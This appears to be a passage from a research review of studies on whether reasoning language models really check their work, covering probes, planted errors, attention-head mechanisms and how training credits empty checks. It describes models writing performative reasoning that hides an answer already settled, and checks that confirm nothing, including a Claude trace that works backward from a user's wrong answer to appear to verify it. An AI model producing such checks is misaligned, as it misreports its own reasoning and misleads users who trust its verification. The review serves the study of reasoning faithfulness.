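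The lens can also detect an answer late. In one proof, a model used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that an expression is at least 16, but the lens still gave 16 a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 one step later, when the model wrote that the minimum value is 16. The researchers acknowledge that the lens may detect readiness to write the answer rather than knowledge of the solution.

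The lens's biggest limitation for studying self-checks is that it tracks only the correct answer. If a model has settled on 341 for the pencil problem, the probability of the correct answer, 351, may be close to zero before and after a check that wrongly confirms 341. It may also stay close to zero if the check replaces 341 with 331.

The paper treats the 314 cases in which the answer never changed as evidence against genuine verification. These cases contained 1,704 confabulated steps, but the researchers had selected those steps because the probability moved by less than 0.02. The average probability was 0.851, and a step that starts there and moves so little cannot fall below the threshold of 0.3. Much of the stability therefore follows from the definition. The probability moved by less than 0.001 in 90.1% of the steps, which is more informative because the definition allowed changes up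 to twenty times as large.

A separate test measured accuracy after replacing a confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the results mainly show that these models can lose almost any single step with little loss of accuracy.

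The researchers also cut traces off at a confabulated step and asked for an answer. On average, this scored 2.8 points higher than cutting at a neighbouring step, but there was no difference on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. The comparison favoured the confabulated step, because the researchers had chosen the one at which the correct answer was most probable.

An extra round of checking did change answers in some of the same models. When the researchers added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to the end of each model's reasoning and let it continue, Qwen 3.5 9B gained 20 points on average and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained 9.6, but Gemma 3 27B gained only 0.7. Some of these gains may not come from verification. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA-Diamond. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so its first attempts may often have lacked a readable answer.

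### Performative reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a method that can also track wrong answers. They study performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, notes in its summary, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, that "performative" doesn't imply deception.

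The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states and predicts which of four options the model will eventually choose, whether or not that option is correct. At each point in the trace, they compared the probe's accuracy with that of a second language model that saw only the text so far. They also tried early answering, in which the model has to answer before it finishes reasoning. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the first model has settled on an answer that its text doesn't yet show.

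This happened mostly on easy questions. Their measure of performativity is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise over the trace, so it is near zero when the two improve together:

| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (hard science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on hard questions was hardly performative, while GPT-OSS's gap was still about half as large as on easy ones. The logit-lens study also found above-average agreement between the text and the lens on GPQA-Diamond, at 70% to 81% of steps. This may not be further evidence that reasoning is less performative on hard questions, because some of the study's models answered few of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, and the text and the lens agree at every step if neither ever reaches the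 right answer.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the difference. In one, the model was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe put its confidence in its answer at over 90% before it began reasoning, yet it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In the other, it was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. It first favoured the answer for Python 2, and its confidence in that answer reached about 90%. At step 38 it wrote that Python 3 behaves differently, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Stopping the model at 90% confidence would have kept the wrong answer.

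Boppana and colleagues also counted "inflection points", their term for places where a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. These overlap with self-checks, but a calm "let me verify" that finds nothing wrong might not count. DeepSeek-R1 traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, and the other traces had 4.5. The researchers conclude that inflection points reflect real uncertainty, and write in their abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The counts show a weaker pattern, since the most confident traces still had almost half as many per step as the others.

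Inflection points also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. On the easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, which suggests that the change had already happened when the model wrote about it. There was no such link on the hard questions. With GPT-OSS, inflection points tended to come before the shifts, and the results changed substantially with the number of steps the researchers looked at.

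### Why a passing check should change nothing

Suppose a model correctly finds 351 and then properly checks it. Deleting the check would leave the answer at 351, and the model's internal state would show that it had settled on 351 before the check. As with confirmatory checks in ordinary traces, we can't tell from either result whether the model did the check or would have acted on a failed one.

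A good check should still make the model more confident, but the increase may be small if the model is already confident. If the check has a discriminating power of 10, a pass raises a probability of 0.99 to 0.999. This change of 0.009 is under the 0.02 limit in the logit-lens study, so a step containing this check could count as confabulated. A probability of 0.85 should rise to 0.98, which would be easy to see. The average in that study was about 0.85, so its flat readings are some evidence that the models weren't learning from what they wrote. This holds only if the lens measures something like confidence that an answer is right, and the Cauchy–Schwarz example suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

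Goodfire notes that it may also be rational for a model to keep checking an answer it is already confident in, if only accuracy matters. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model wrote 68% less on the easy questions and kept 96.7% of its original accuracy. Most of the text they cut was unnecessary, but without it the model lost about 3% of its correct answers.

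The sufficiency half of the True-Thinking Score partly avoids the problem of passing checks, because it tests whether a correct check can lead the model to the right answer when the earlier steps are wrong. But the model still has to answer immediately from a trace that now contradicts itself. A careful solver who found 393 in the working and 391 in the check would want to go back and see which was right.

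### Checks after a planted error

A check that follows an error should change the answer, so the most direct test is to plant an error and let the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata did this with nine open models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They took reasoning traces that had led to right answers and inserted a disruption, such as a faulty step or a false mathematical fact, at one of five points. Each model then continued its own trace eight times, and it counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right.

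The models nearly always recovered. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest, and the two strongest stayed above 99% after up to five faulty steps with reasoning in between. In one trace, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem.

Expressions of doubt like this one became more common right after a disruption and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. They were slightly more frequent in traces that ended in a right answer. When the researchers had another model reword the trace so far without changing its content, about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, compared with 15% in undisturbed traces, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other intervention. This suggests that doubt helps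 models recover, although the rewording may also have affected them in other ways. Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error raised the share of logic problems on which the models were robust by about one percentage point or less, perhaps because they already doubted such errors without it.

This does not prove that models check well. A model can recover by ignoring the planted step or solving the problem afresh. Another language model wrote the errors, so their style may have made them stand out. Even when a step from another model was correct, one of the models wrote "Wait" before accepting it. Some of the planted steps may also have been correct. In the paper's example of a faulty step, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 500 plus that number, and the result is 12 less than nine times the original. The first claim is true, and the second is given in the problem.

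Smaller errors in the model's own wording are a harder test. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) shifts a decimal point or swaps an operator in the first 100 tokens of an answer, and reports that models can correct such errors as they continue. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models that had practised verifying their own solutions recovered from planted mistakes more often than models that had not, which suggests that checking has some effect on answers.

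These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who saw models ignore checks. The main difference is probably that Zhao and colleagues made the model answer immediately after a check already in the text, whereas von Recum and colleagues let it write as much as it liked after the error. A model may fail to use a check it has already written and still notice the contradiction if it can keep writing.

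Recovery from planted errors also doesn't mean that models catch their own. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, which may partly explain why models recovered much more often in this study than they correct their own mistakes on hard mathematics.

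## What does a model compute when it checks a sum?

Researchers also use planted errors to study what happens inside a model when it checks a sum. They give the model the same solution with and without a mistake, then trace which parts of the network respond to the difference. In the small models studied so far, those parts mostly compare numbers already in the text, and the model's own calculation has little effect on whether it judges the sum correct.

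Each of a model's layers contains attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier tokens. One head might link a number to its previous appearance in the text. Information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, but never down, so a head in layer 12 can't use a result that the model doesn't compute until layer 22. If the model writes the result down, however, it becomes part of the text and is fed into the first layer. To find out which layer first contains a piece of information, researchers train a probe on the hidden states of each layer.

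### Comparing numbers instead of adding them

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each problem was a short story that required adding two single-digit numbers. The model saw a finished solution, such as "5+8=13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and had to complete a sentence saying whether the solution was valid. It could not write any working of its own first.

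The researchers put a wrong number, such as 16, in the equation, the final answer, or both. A model scored only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct one.

| Model | Error in the equation | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
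| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models could do these sums, giving the right total every time when the text stopped at the equals sign. Yet the mathematical version of Qwen caught nearly all errors that appeared once and almost none that appeared twice. If it accepted all the correct solutions, it also accepted 96.6% of those with a repeated error, which would give its verdict a discriminating power of only 1.04.

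To find out why, Bertolazzi and colleagues traced which connections in the network affected the verdict. Fewer than one in a thousand connections were enough to reproduce the verdict almost completely. Many of these involved "consistency heads", which sit in the lower and middle layers and respond when digits in the equation and the final answer match. If the equation has 16 and the answer has 13, one such head in Qwen-2.5-1.5B links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both have 16, it links both pairs of digits, as it does for a correct solution.

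The researchers then took the attention patterns of six of these heads from a solution with a single error, amplified them about threefold, and inserted them while the model read a solution with a repeated error. The model became much better at rejecting repeated errors. These heads can therefore control the verdict, although the amplification makes it harder to tell how much they normally contribute.

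In most of the models, probes could decode the correct total only in the upper layers, above the ones that compare the digits, so the comparison can't use the model's own sum.

On the pencil problem, a check of this sort would pass "17×23=381, so there were 381 pencils" because the two numbers agree. It would flag "17×23=381, so there were 391 pencils", even though 391 is the correct product. Copying a wrong number from one line to the next makes a solution look more consistent, so the model can miss an error it would otherwise have caught.

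Two other results support this explanation. Phi-3 was the only model in which probes found much information about the correct total in the middle layers, and it was the best at catching repeated errors. This correlation rests on one model, but Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They copied a hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the correct total was available, and added it back at layer 1. The share of repeated errors that the model caught rose by around 81%, presumably percentage points, with little loss on single errors. The same change helped Phi-3 and the mathematical Qwen considerably, but was less successful with Llama.

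Writing out a fresh calculation might have the same effect. If the model writes "5+8=13" before giving its verdict, the 13 enters the network at the first layer, and the consistency heads can compare it with the 16. This would explain why a check that consists only of a tick is particularly bad at catching a repeated error. However, the study tested only immediate verdicts, and a model that has just read "5+8=16" might copy the 16 instead of doing the addition.

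Current leading models would presumably reject 5+8=16 at once. It is unknown whether they also rely on matching digits when a calculation is too hard for a single pass.

### Recognising a target

In *The Validation Gap*, the models judged solutions that someone else had written. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines checks that a model writes during its own search. The task is CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

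The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on these puzzles with the recipe used for DeepSeek's early reasoning model. The trained model's traces became very uniform. The model tried one combination after another and marked each attempt "(this works)" or, if the target was 28, for example, "(not 28)", so the researchers knew exactly where each check took place.

In one published trace, the model has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. On its first attempt, it calculates 40−14−20 as −10 instead of 6 and writes "(not 28)". It finds 40×14/20=28 on the fifth attempt. The first verdict is right even though the arithmetic is wrong, because the check only needed to compare the number the model had written with the target.

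The researchers found weights in the later layers that, when active, make words like "success" and "correct" more likely, and others that do the same for words like "failed". The words for failure were often Chinese. Switching off the "success" weights made the model less certain, but it still usually wrote "this works" after a correct solution.

Switching off attention heads had a much larger effect. When the model had just found a solution, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. When the researchers disabled all 33 and ran the model on 300 puzzles it had previously solved, it nearly always failed to recognise its correct solutions and kept searching. Disabling just three of the heads, all in layer 17, had the same effect and sharply reduced the activity of the "success" weights. It seems that these heads bring in the target number,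 and a match then activates the weights that lead the model to write "this works".

Disabling other small sets of heads also stopped the model from recognising its solutions, so these three are not the whole mechanism. In the original Qwen model, before the training on puzzles, the 33 heads mattered about as much as they did after it, but the three mattered less. Lee, Sun and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened an existing mechanism.

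They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, and had to disable hundreds of heads to disrupt its checking. Even then, it often rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Damaging a single step is less effective when a model can return to a result in writing.

CountDown makes checking unusually easy because the prompt contains the number that a correct solution must reach. The researchers call this context-based verification. Most problems require what they call prior-based verification, which relies on the model's general knowledge. The pencil problem doesn't include its answer, 351, so a head has no target to look up.

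Even when there is a target, a written result that matches it can be wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that had to make 406 and wrote 261+278−229+194=406. The left side equals 504. A check that only compares the written result with the target would miss this error, because the error is in the arithmetic before the equals sign.

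The experiments with disabled heads also made the model reject correct solutions, so they didn't test false checks, in which a model accepts a wrong one. Lee, Sun and colleagues do give a few examples of false checks. After they pushed the hidden states towards "success", the model announced a solution it hadn't found. They don't show how often this happens without such interference.

### The right sum behind a wrong answer

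A model may contain information about the right sum even when it writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They trained probes on its hidden states at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer, using a set of sums, half of which it got wrong. In the later layers, the probes identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. They were about as accurate at predicting the digit the model was about to write.

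The researchers could read the digits of the two numbers to be added from the hidden state in layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could not find the sum until much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have found the sum in layer 5 too, so they must depend on something the model computes in between. The researchers cautiously conclude that the model has partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe cleans up. The first digit also gives little more than the sum's rough size, and a model could estimate that well but still be unable to produce all three digits.

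Sun and colleagues compared the right digit with the one the model was about to write, and could detect most errors before they appeared in the text. Their detectors were over 90% accurate on plain sums and 80% to 90% on the steps of worked solutions to school problems.

The model itself made much less use of this information. In the worked solutions, a detector flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. After each one, the researchers added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step" and had the model repeat the calculation. It corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). With a more forceful message, it corrected only 16 and changed one of the 22 correct steps to a wrong one.

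The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which needed only the first digit, while the model had to get the whole number right. Still, the model may not be able to use a digit that a probe can read, even after a message points to the faulty step. These results all come from addition, and mostly from one small model.

### Double-checking a cosine

A check can also start from the answer it is supposed to test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem involved multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4, and asked the model to double-check, as *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* confirms.

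Claude 3.5 Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. It wrote 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4, which appeared to confirm the user's answer. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and multiplying that by 5 gives about 3.8.

To find out where the 0.8 came from, the researchers built a more interpretable approximation of the model and traced which concepts influenced the output. The 4 came from the user's message, and the 5 came from the multiplication the model was about to do. Together they activated a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8". When the researchers suppressed these features in the real model, it became less likely to write 0.8.

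They also varied the user's answer, and the model's working consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. If the suggested answer is x, the check amounts to

cosine = x ÷ 5, and then 5 × (x ÷ 5) = x.

The final multiplication is correct for every x, so it can't reveal a wrong x. Only an answer above 5 or below −5 would look suspicious, because it would require a cosine above 1 or below −1. For any answer in between, the check has a discriminating power of 1, meaning that it passes right and wrong answers alike.

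This is a circular check, like adding the 40 pencils back to the 341 that remained. It is harder to spot because the 0.8 looks like a fresh calculation, whereas anyone who follows the pencil trace can see where the 341 came from. It isn't strictly a self-check, because the user supplied the answer being tested. But a candidate answer earlier in a trace is also part of the model's input, so a model could work backwards from its own answer in the same way.

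Claude behaved differently when it could do the calculation. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, it correctly worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though it wavered somewhat. This suggests that the model works backwards when it can't work forwards, but two problems are not enough to establish that.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of their prompts, and they chose to present successful cases. Their method also doesn't show why the model attended to the user's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning-trained model.

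### Errors in the model's own text

Who appears to have made an error can also affect whether a model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and then let the model continue. If it corrects the user but not itself, it must have been capable of correcting the error. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

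blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's text) ÷ P(right answer | error in the user's text)

For example, if a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's text and 20% of those in its own, its blind spot is 75%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The test used about 2,000 problems, ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

In the simplest example, the error is the statement that 1+1 is 3. The model corrects this when a user writes it, but when the statement is in the model's own reply, the model ends the reply there, so the check is missing rather than false. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of its position. The positions differ because a model has to respond to a user's message but can stop after its own statement.

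Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that stopping is a large part of the problem. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 11.7% of the errors in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, and turning the reasoning mode on instead raised it to 84.3%. The model could evidently correct most of these errors when made to continue.

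Reasoning-trained models had little or no blind spot on average, and some recovered slightly better from errors in their own text than from errors in the user's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was an exception, recovering from 91% of the user's errors on the trivial questions but only 46% of its own.

Stopping too early can't explain every case in which models are lenient with themselves. Jin and colleagues found that models favoured their own wrong answers over another model's even when asked directly for a verdict. But the two sets of answers contained different mistakes, so a model may be worse at spotting its own only because they occur where its knowledge is weakest. Tsui avoids this problem by using identical errors, though the model didn't make those errors itself.

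### Missing ability or ability not used

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they had the ability to catch those errors but had not used it. They may have missed the rest either because they couldn't find them or because they didn't look properly. Still, the result suggests that missing ability plays a much bigger role in models' natural mistakes than the 64.5% blind spot for planted errors would imply.

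The repeated errors in *The Validation Gap* look like unused ability, because every model could do the sums. But the models needed another step to use their own total in the check, since it appeared in later layers than the ones that compared the numbers. With the cosine, the model couldn't get the answer in one step. A patient solver could still have worked it out on paper, or said that it couldn't do the calculation. Gemma's additions fall somewhere in between, because the model had some information about the right sum but seldom produced it on a second attempt.

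One way to tell whether a model can't correct an error or just didn't is to give it more room to write. If it then corrects the error, it already had the ability, as with most of the errors that models corrected after "Wait". Reasoning-trained models already have plenty of room, yet they correct few of their wrong answers on hard mathematics. They probably lack the ability to correct many of the others, though the deeper reflection that Chen and colleagues prompted suggests that they could correct some.

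## Why does training produce checks that test nothing?

One common explanation for empty checks is that training never rewards a model for doing real ones. The argument goes like this:

1. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer.
2. A right solution with a real check therefore scores the same as a right solution with an empty check.
3. Common training methods credit every token of a right solution alike, so the words of the empty check get as much credit as the words of the real one.
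4. Training therefore gives the model no reason to prefer real checks.

The first three steps are roughly true of R1-Zero, the early reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company chose this kind of reward, rather than using a second model to grade solutions, because models learn to exploit such graders in large-scale training. The fourth step is too strong, because a real check sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

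### How training shares out the credit

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to the same question and scores each against the others:

credit = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the pencil problem and six are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75×0.25), or 0.433. Each solution's credit is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so a right solution gets 0.25÷0.433=+0.58 and a wrong one gets −0.75÷0.433=−1.73. Every token in a solution receives that solution's credit. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely in the same context and tokens with negative credit less likely.

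If one correct solution contains "10×23=230, 7×23=161, total 391" and another contains only "17×23=391 ✓", both checks get +0.58 per token. In wrong solutions, a check that correctly rejects 341 gets −1.73 if the model then settles on 331, and so does a tick that approves 341. The method therefore penalizes a model as much for finding an error it can't repair as for missing it.

The credit depends on how many of the eight solutions are right:

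| Right solutions out of eight | Credit per token, right solution | Credit per token, wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight solutions are right, the model learns nothing from the group about its checks, real or empty. This is common. In *SRPO* (2025), a team at the Chinese company Kuaishou trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way and found that nearly half of the groups had identical rewards, typically because the model kept solving easy problems.

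Some training methods don't credit all tokens equally. PPO, an older one, usually trains a second model to predict the reward from an unfinished solution, so a token can get more credit if it raises the predicted reward. In principle, this could separate a useful check from an idle one. The supplement to the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that this prediction is especially difficult for long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on.

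GRPO also divides each solution's credit by its length. A wrong solution of 1,000 tokens gets about −0.0017 per token, while one of 4,000 tokens gets about −0.0004. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this favours long wrong answers and short right ones. When they removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, a small model's wrong answers became much shorter. They found the same length bias in five popular implementations of PPO. Empty checks are an easy way to lengthen a wrong answer, so the bias may encourage them, but the researchers didn't measure what the extra text contained.

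### Equal credit is not encouragement

Apart from chance and the length bias, the reward makes the tick neither more nor less likely, even though the tick got +0.58 in the credit calculation. Among attempts that have already reached 391 correctly, some continue with a tick and others go straight to subtracting the 40 pencils. Both kinds end up right and get the same credit. Because the probabilities of all possible continuations have to add up to 1, pushing each of them up equally changes nothing on average.

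The argument therefore explains why empty checks can survive training, but not where they come from. They may spread from problems where checking helps. A model doesn't learn a separate rule for every situation, so training that makes "let me verify" more likely after a difficult sum may also make it more likely after an easy one. This is plausible, but none of the studies discussed here tests it directly.

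### When real checks pay

The main objection to the argument is that real checks raise the chance of a right answer, so training should favour them over empty ones. It should, to the extent that they do. If a is again the share of results that are right before the check, c the catch rate and s the share of right results that the check spoils, the check raises the expected reward by

gain = (1 − a) × c − a × s

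An empty check that changes nothing has a gain of zero. Here are some invented figures for a real check that spoils no right results:

| Situation | Right before the check | Wrong results repaired | Gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent slips that a second look can fix | 60% | 50% | 20 points |
| Easy problem, rare slips | 98% | 50% | 1 point |
| Hard problem, wrong idea | 30% | 3% | 2 points |

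Training pushes strongly towards real checking in the first case and weakly in the other two. On the easy problem there are few errors to correct, and most groups contain no wrong solution to learn from. On the hard problem errors are common, but checking rarely leads to a right answer, even if it often detects that something is wrong.

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, more than five million in all, so even the weak pressure from a gain of one or two points could have added up to some effect. But training reinforces whatever improves the final answer, and the model's first attempt may be easier to improve than its checking.

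Training strongly favors accurate checks in the CountDown puzzles described earlier, because a model that wrote "this works" at random would often submit a wrong answer and lose the reward. The model trained there did learn a check that affected what it did next.

In the Kuaishou team's experiments, a model trained only on mathematics learned to re-examine its steps, while one trained only on programming produced little explicit reasoning. In one published example from the programming-only model, the reasoning section is empty. These descriptions come from selected examples, but they fit the idea that an outcome reward encourages checking only where checking helps.

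### Where "wait" comes from

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reflection had emerged in R1-Zero through reinforcement learning, without being explicitly taught. The *Nature* supplement supports this with counts of ten words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "verify", "check", "but" and "however". The combined count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

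These word counts don't show whether the model corrected more errors. Longer traces also contain more of almost every word. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that R1-Zero's solutions to 500 school competition problems were about eight times as long as those of the model it started from. If the traces in DeepSeek's count grew by a similar factor, reflective words as a group did not become a larger share of the text. "Wait" may have, since the model almost never used it at first, but its spikes began around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution.

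R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had been pretrained to predict a huge collection of text but not yet trained as an assistant. When Liu, Chen and colleagues gave this base model the same 500 problems, it already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It probably learned this from its pretraining text. According to DeepSeek's supplement, that text contained a lot of worked reasoning, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include these on purpose.

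Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested whether reflection was associated with correct answers. They picked questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 solutions to each, and compared the accuracy of solutions with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the solutions with reflection were no more accurate. This doesn't show that the reflection was useless, because a model may reflect more when an attempt is going badly, and accuracy can't differ much on a question the model nearly always gets right.

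Other base models reflect too, though sometimes very rarely. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found unprompted reflection in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500, far less than in models that had learned from the traces of a reasoning-trained model. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that partly trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 pointed out errors more often as pretraining went on. On a test of reasoning about code, the models seemed able to talk about errors before they could correct them.

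The most detailed history of a single word comes from Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They counted "wait" in the output of 120 models and training stages. OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage, is the clearest case:

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 4.0 |
| Finished base model | 4.9 |
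| After reinforcement learning from the base | about 12.7 |

Mid-training is a later stage of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text, which in this case included reasoning traces. The model therefore learned the word from its training data, and reinforcement learning made the word more common.

Reinforcement learning hardly ever introduced the word "wait" when the base model lacked it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 such runs. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. One of these models improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, when developers fine-tuned 14 models to imitate reasoning traces, 13 picked up the word, although their base models lacked it.

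Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct traces full of sentences starting with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6% and the word had vanished. The word also vanished when they set a much higher length limit, so a tight limit was not the cause. If all the checks beginning with "Wait" had been important to the model's answers, training should have kept them or replaced them with checks in other words.

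These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, nearly all of them trained on mathematics. The results also track the word "wait", and a model can check its work without writing it.

### Reports that checking grows

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, reached a different conclusion by counting behaviour instead of words. They trained ten base models with an outcome reward and had GPT-4o decide which solutions contained verification or backtracking. In Mistral-Small-24B, these behaviours rose from nearly 0% of solutions to about 50%. Verification and the listing of cases also became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Little changed in Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B, which already checked a lot before training.

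At least some of the new checks were real. In one example, the trained Mistral model substituted its first solution back into the original expression, found that it failed, wrote "let's try another possibility" and reached the right answer. The study counts solutions that contain checking but doesn't report how often the checks corrected an error.

The Mistral result may not conflict with the study of "wait". Kou and colleagues also measured the Mistral model that Zeng and colleagues trained, and it almost never wrote "wait". It seems to have learned to check in other words, which makes "wait" a poor proxy for checking in this model.

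Model judges can also mislabel revisions, however. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one model judge's labels on the same sentences, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the judge marked revisions in the base model's text that the experts did not. A second judge's labels showed a rise, as the experts' did. GPT-4o may have been reliable on the Mistral solutions, but a rise reported by a single model judge needs some human checking.

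Better evidence that training can improve checking comes from a test with planted errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without an arithmetic mistake and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences:

| | After a mistake | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

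The model became more likely to write "wait" whether or not it had made a mistake, but the increase was much larger after a mistake. If we treat the absence of "wait" as a passed check, the check's discriminating power rose from about 1.5 to 2.8. So outcome-reward training made this model's inherited use of "wait" a better sign of a mistake. The test doesn't show whether the model then corrected the mistake, and other training recipes had different effects. When OLMo-3 had first been fine-tuned on worked examples, reinforcement learning barely changed how well "wait" signaled mistakes.

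### Learning to check by imitation

Many models learn to check their work from another model's reasoning traces. Developers usually keep only the traces that end in a right answer, which separates real checks from empty ones no better than an outcome reward does.

Kang and colleagues, who found that most reflections in finished models are confirmatory, also tested how training on such reflections affects a model. They collected traces that ended in a right answer and stated that answer more than six times. They then made six training sets by cutting the traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write the final answer from there. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer problems. The set cut at the sixth answer covered 3,405, compared with 6,754 for the set cut at the first.

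The researchers fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set of traces and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. On average, training on traces cut at the sixth answer gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on traces cut at the first. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers. Checking after the first answer added only 0.3 points, though the models had learned to keep going and wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after it.

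Oddly, examples of rechecking improved first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces help the model on new problems by showing several ways to solve the same problem. The models may also have learned to check better *before* stating an answer. Any error they caught at that stage would count towards the 3.75 points, and reasoning-trained models seem to do most of their checking then. The experiment therefore shows that later checks added little, but not that the models learned nothing about checking.

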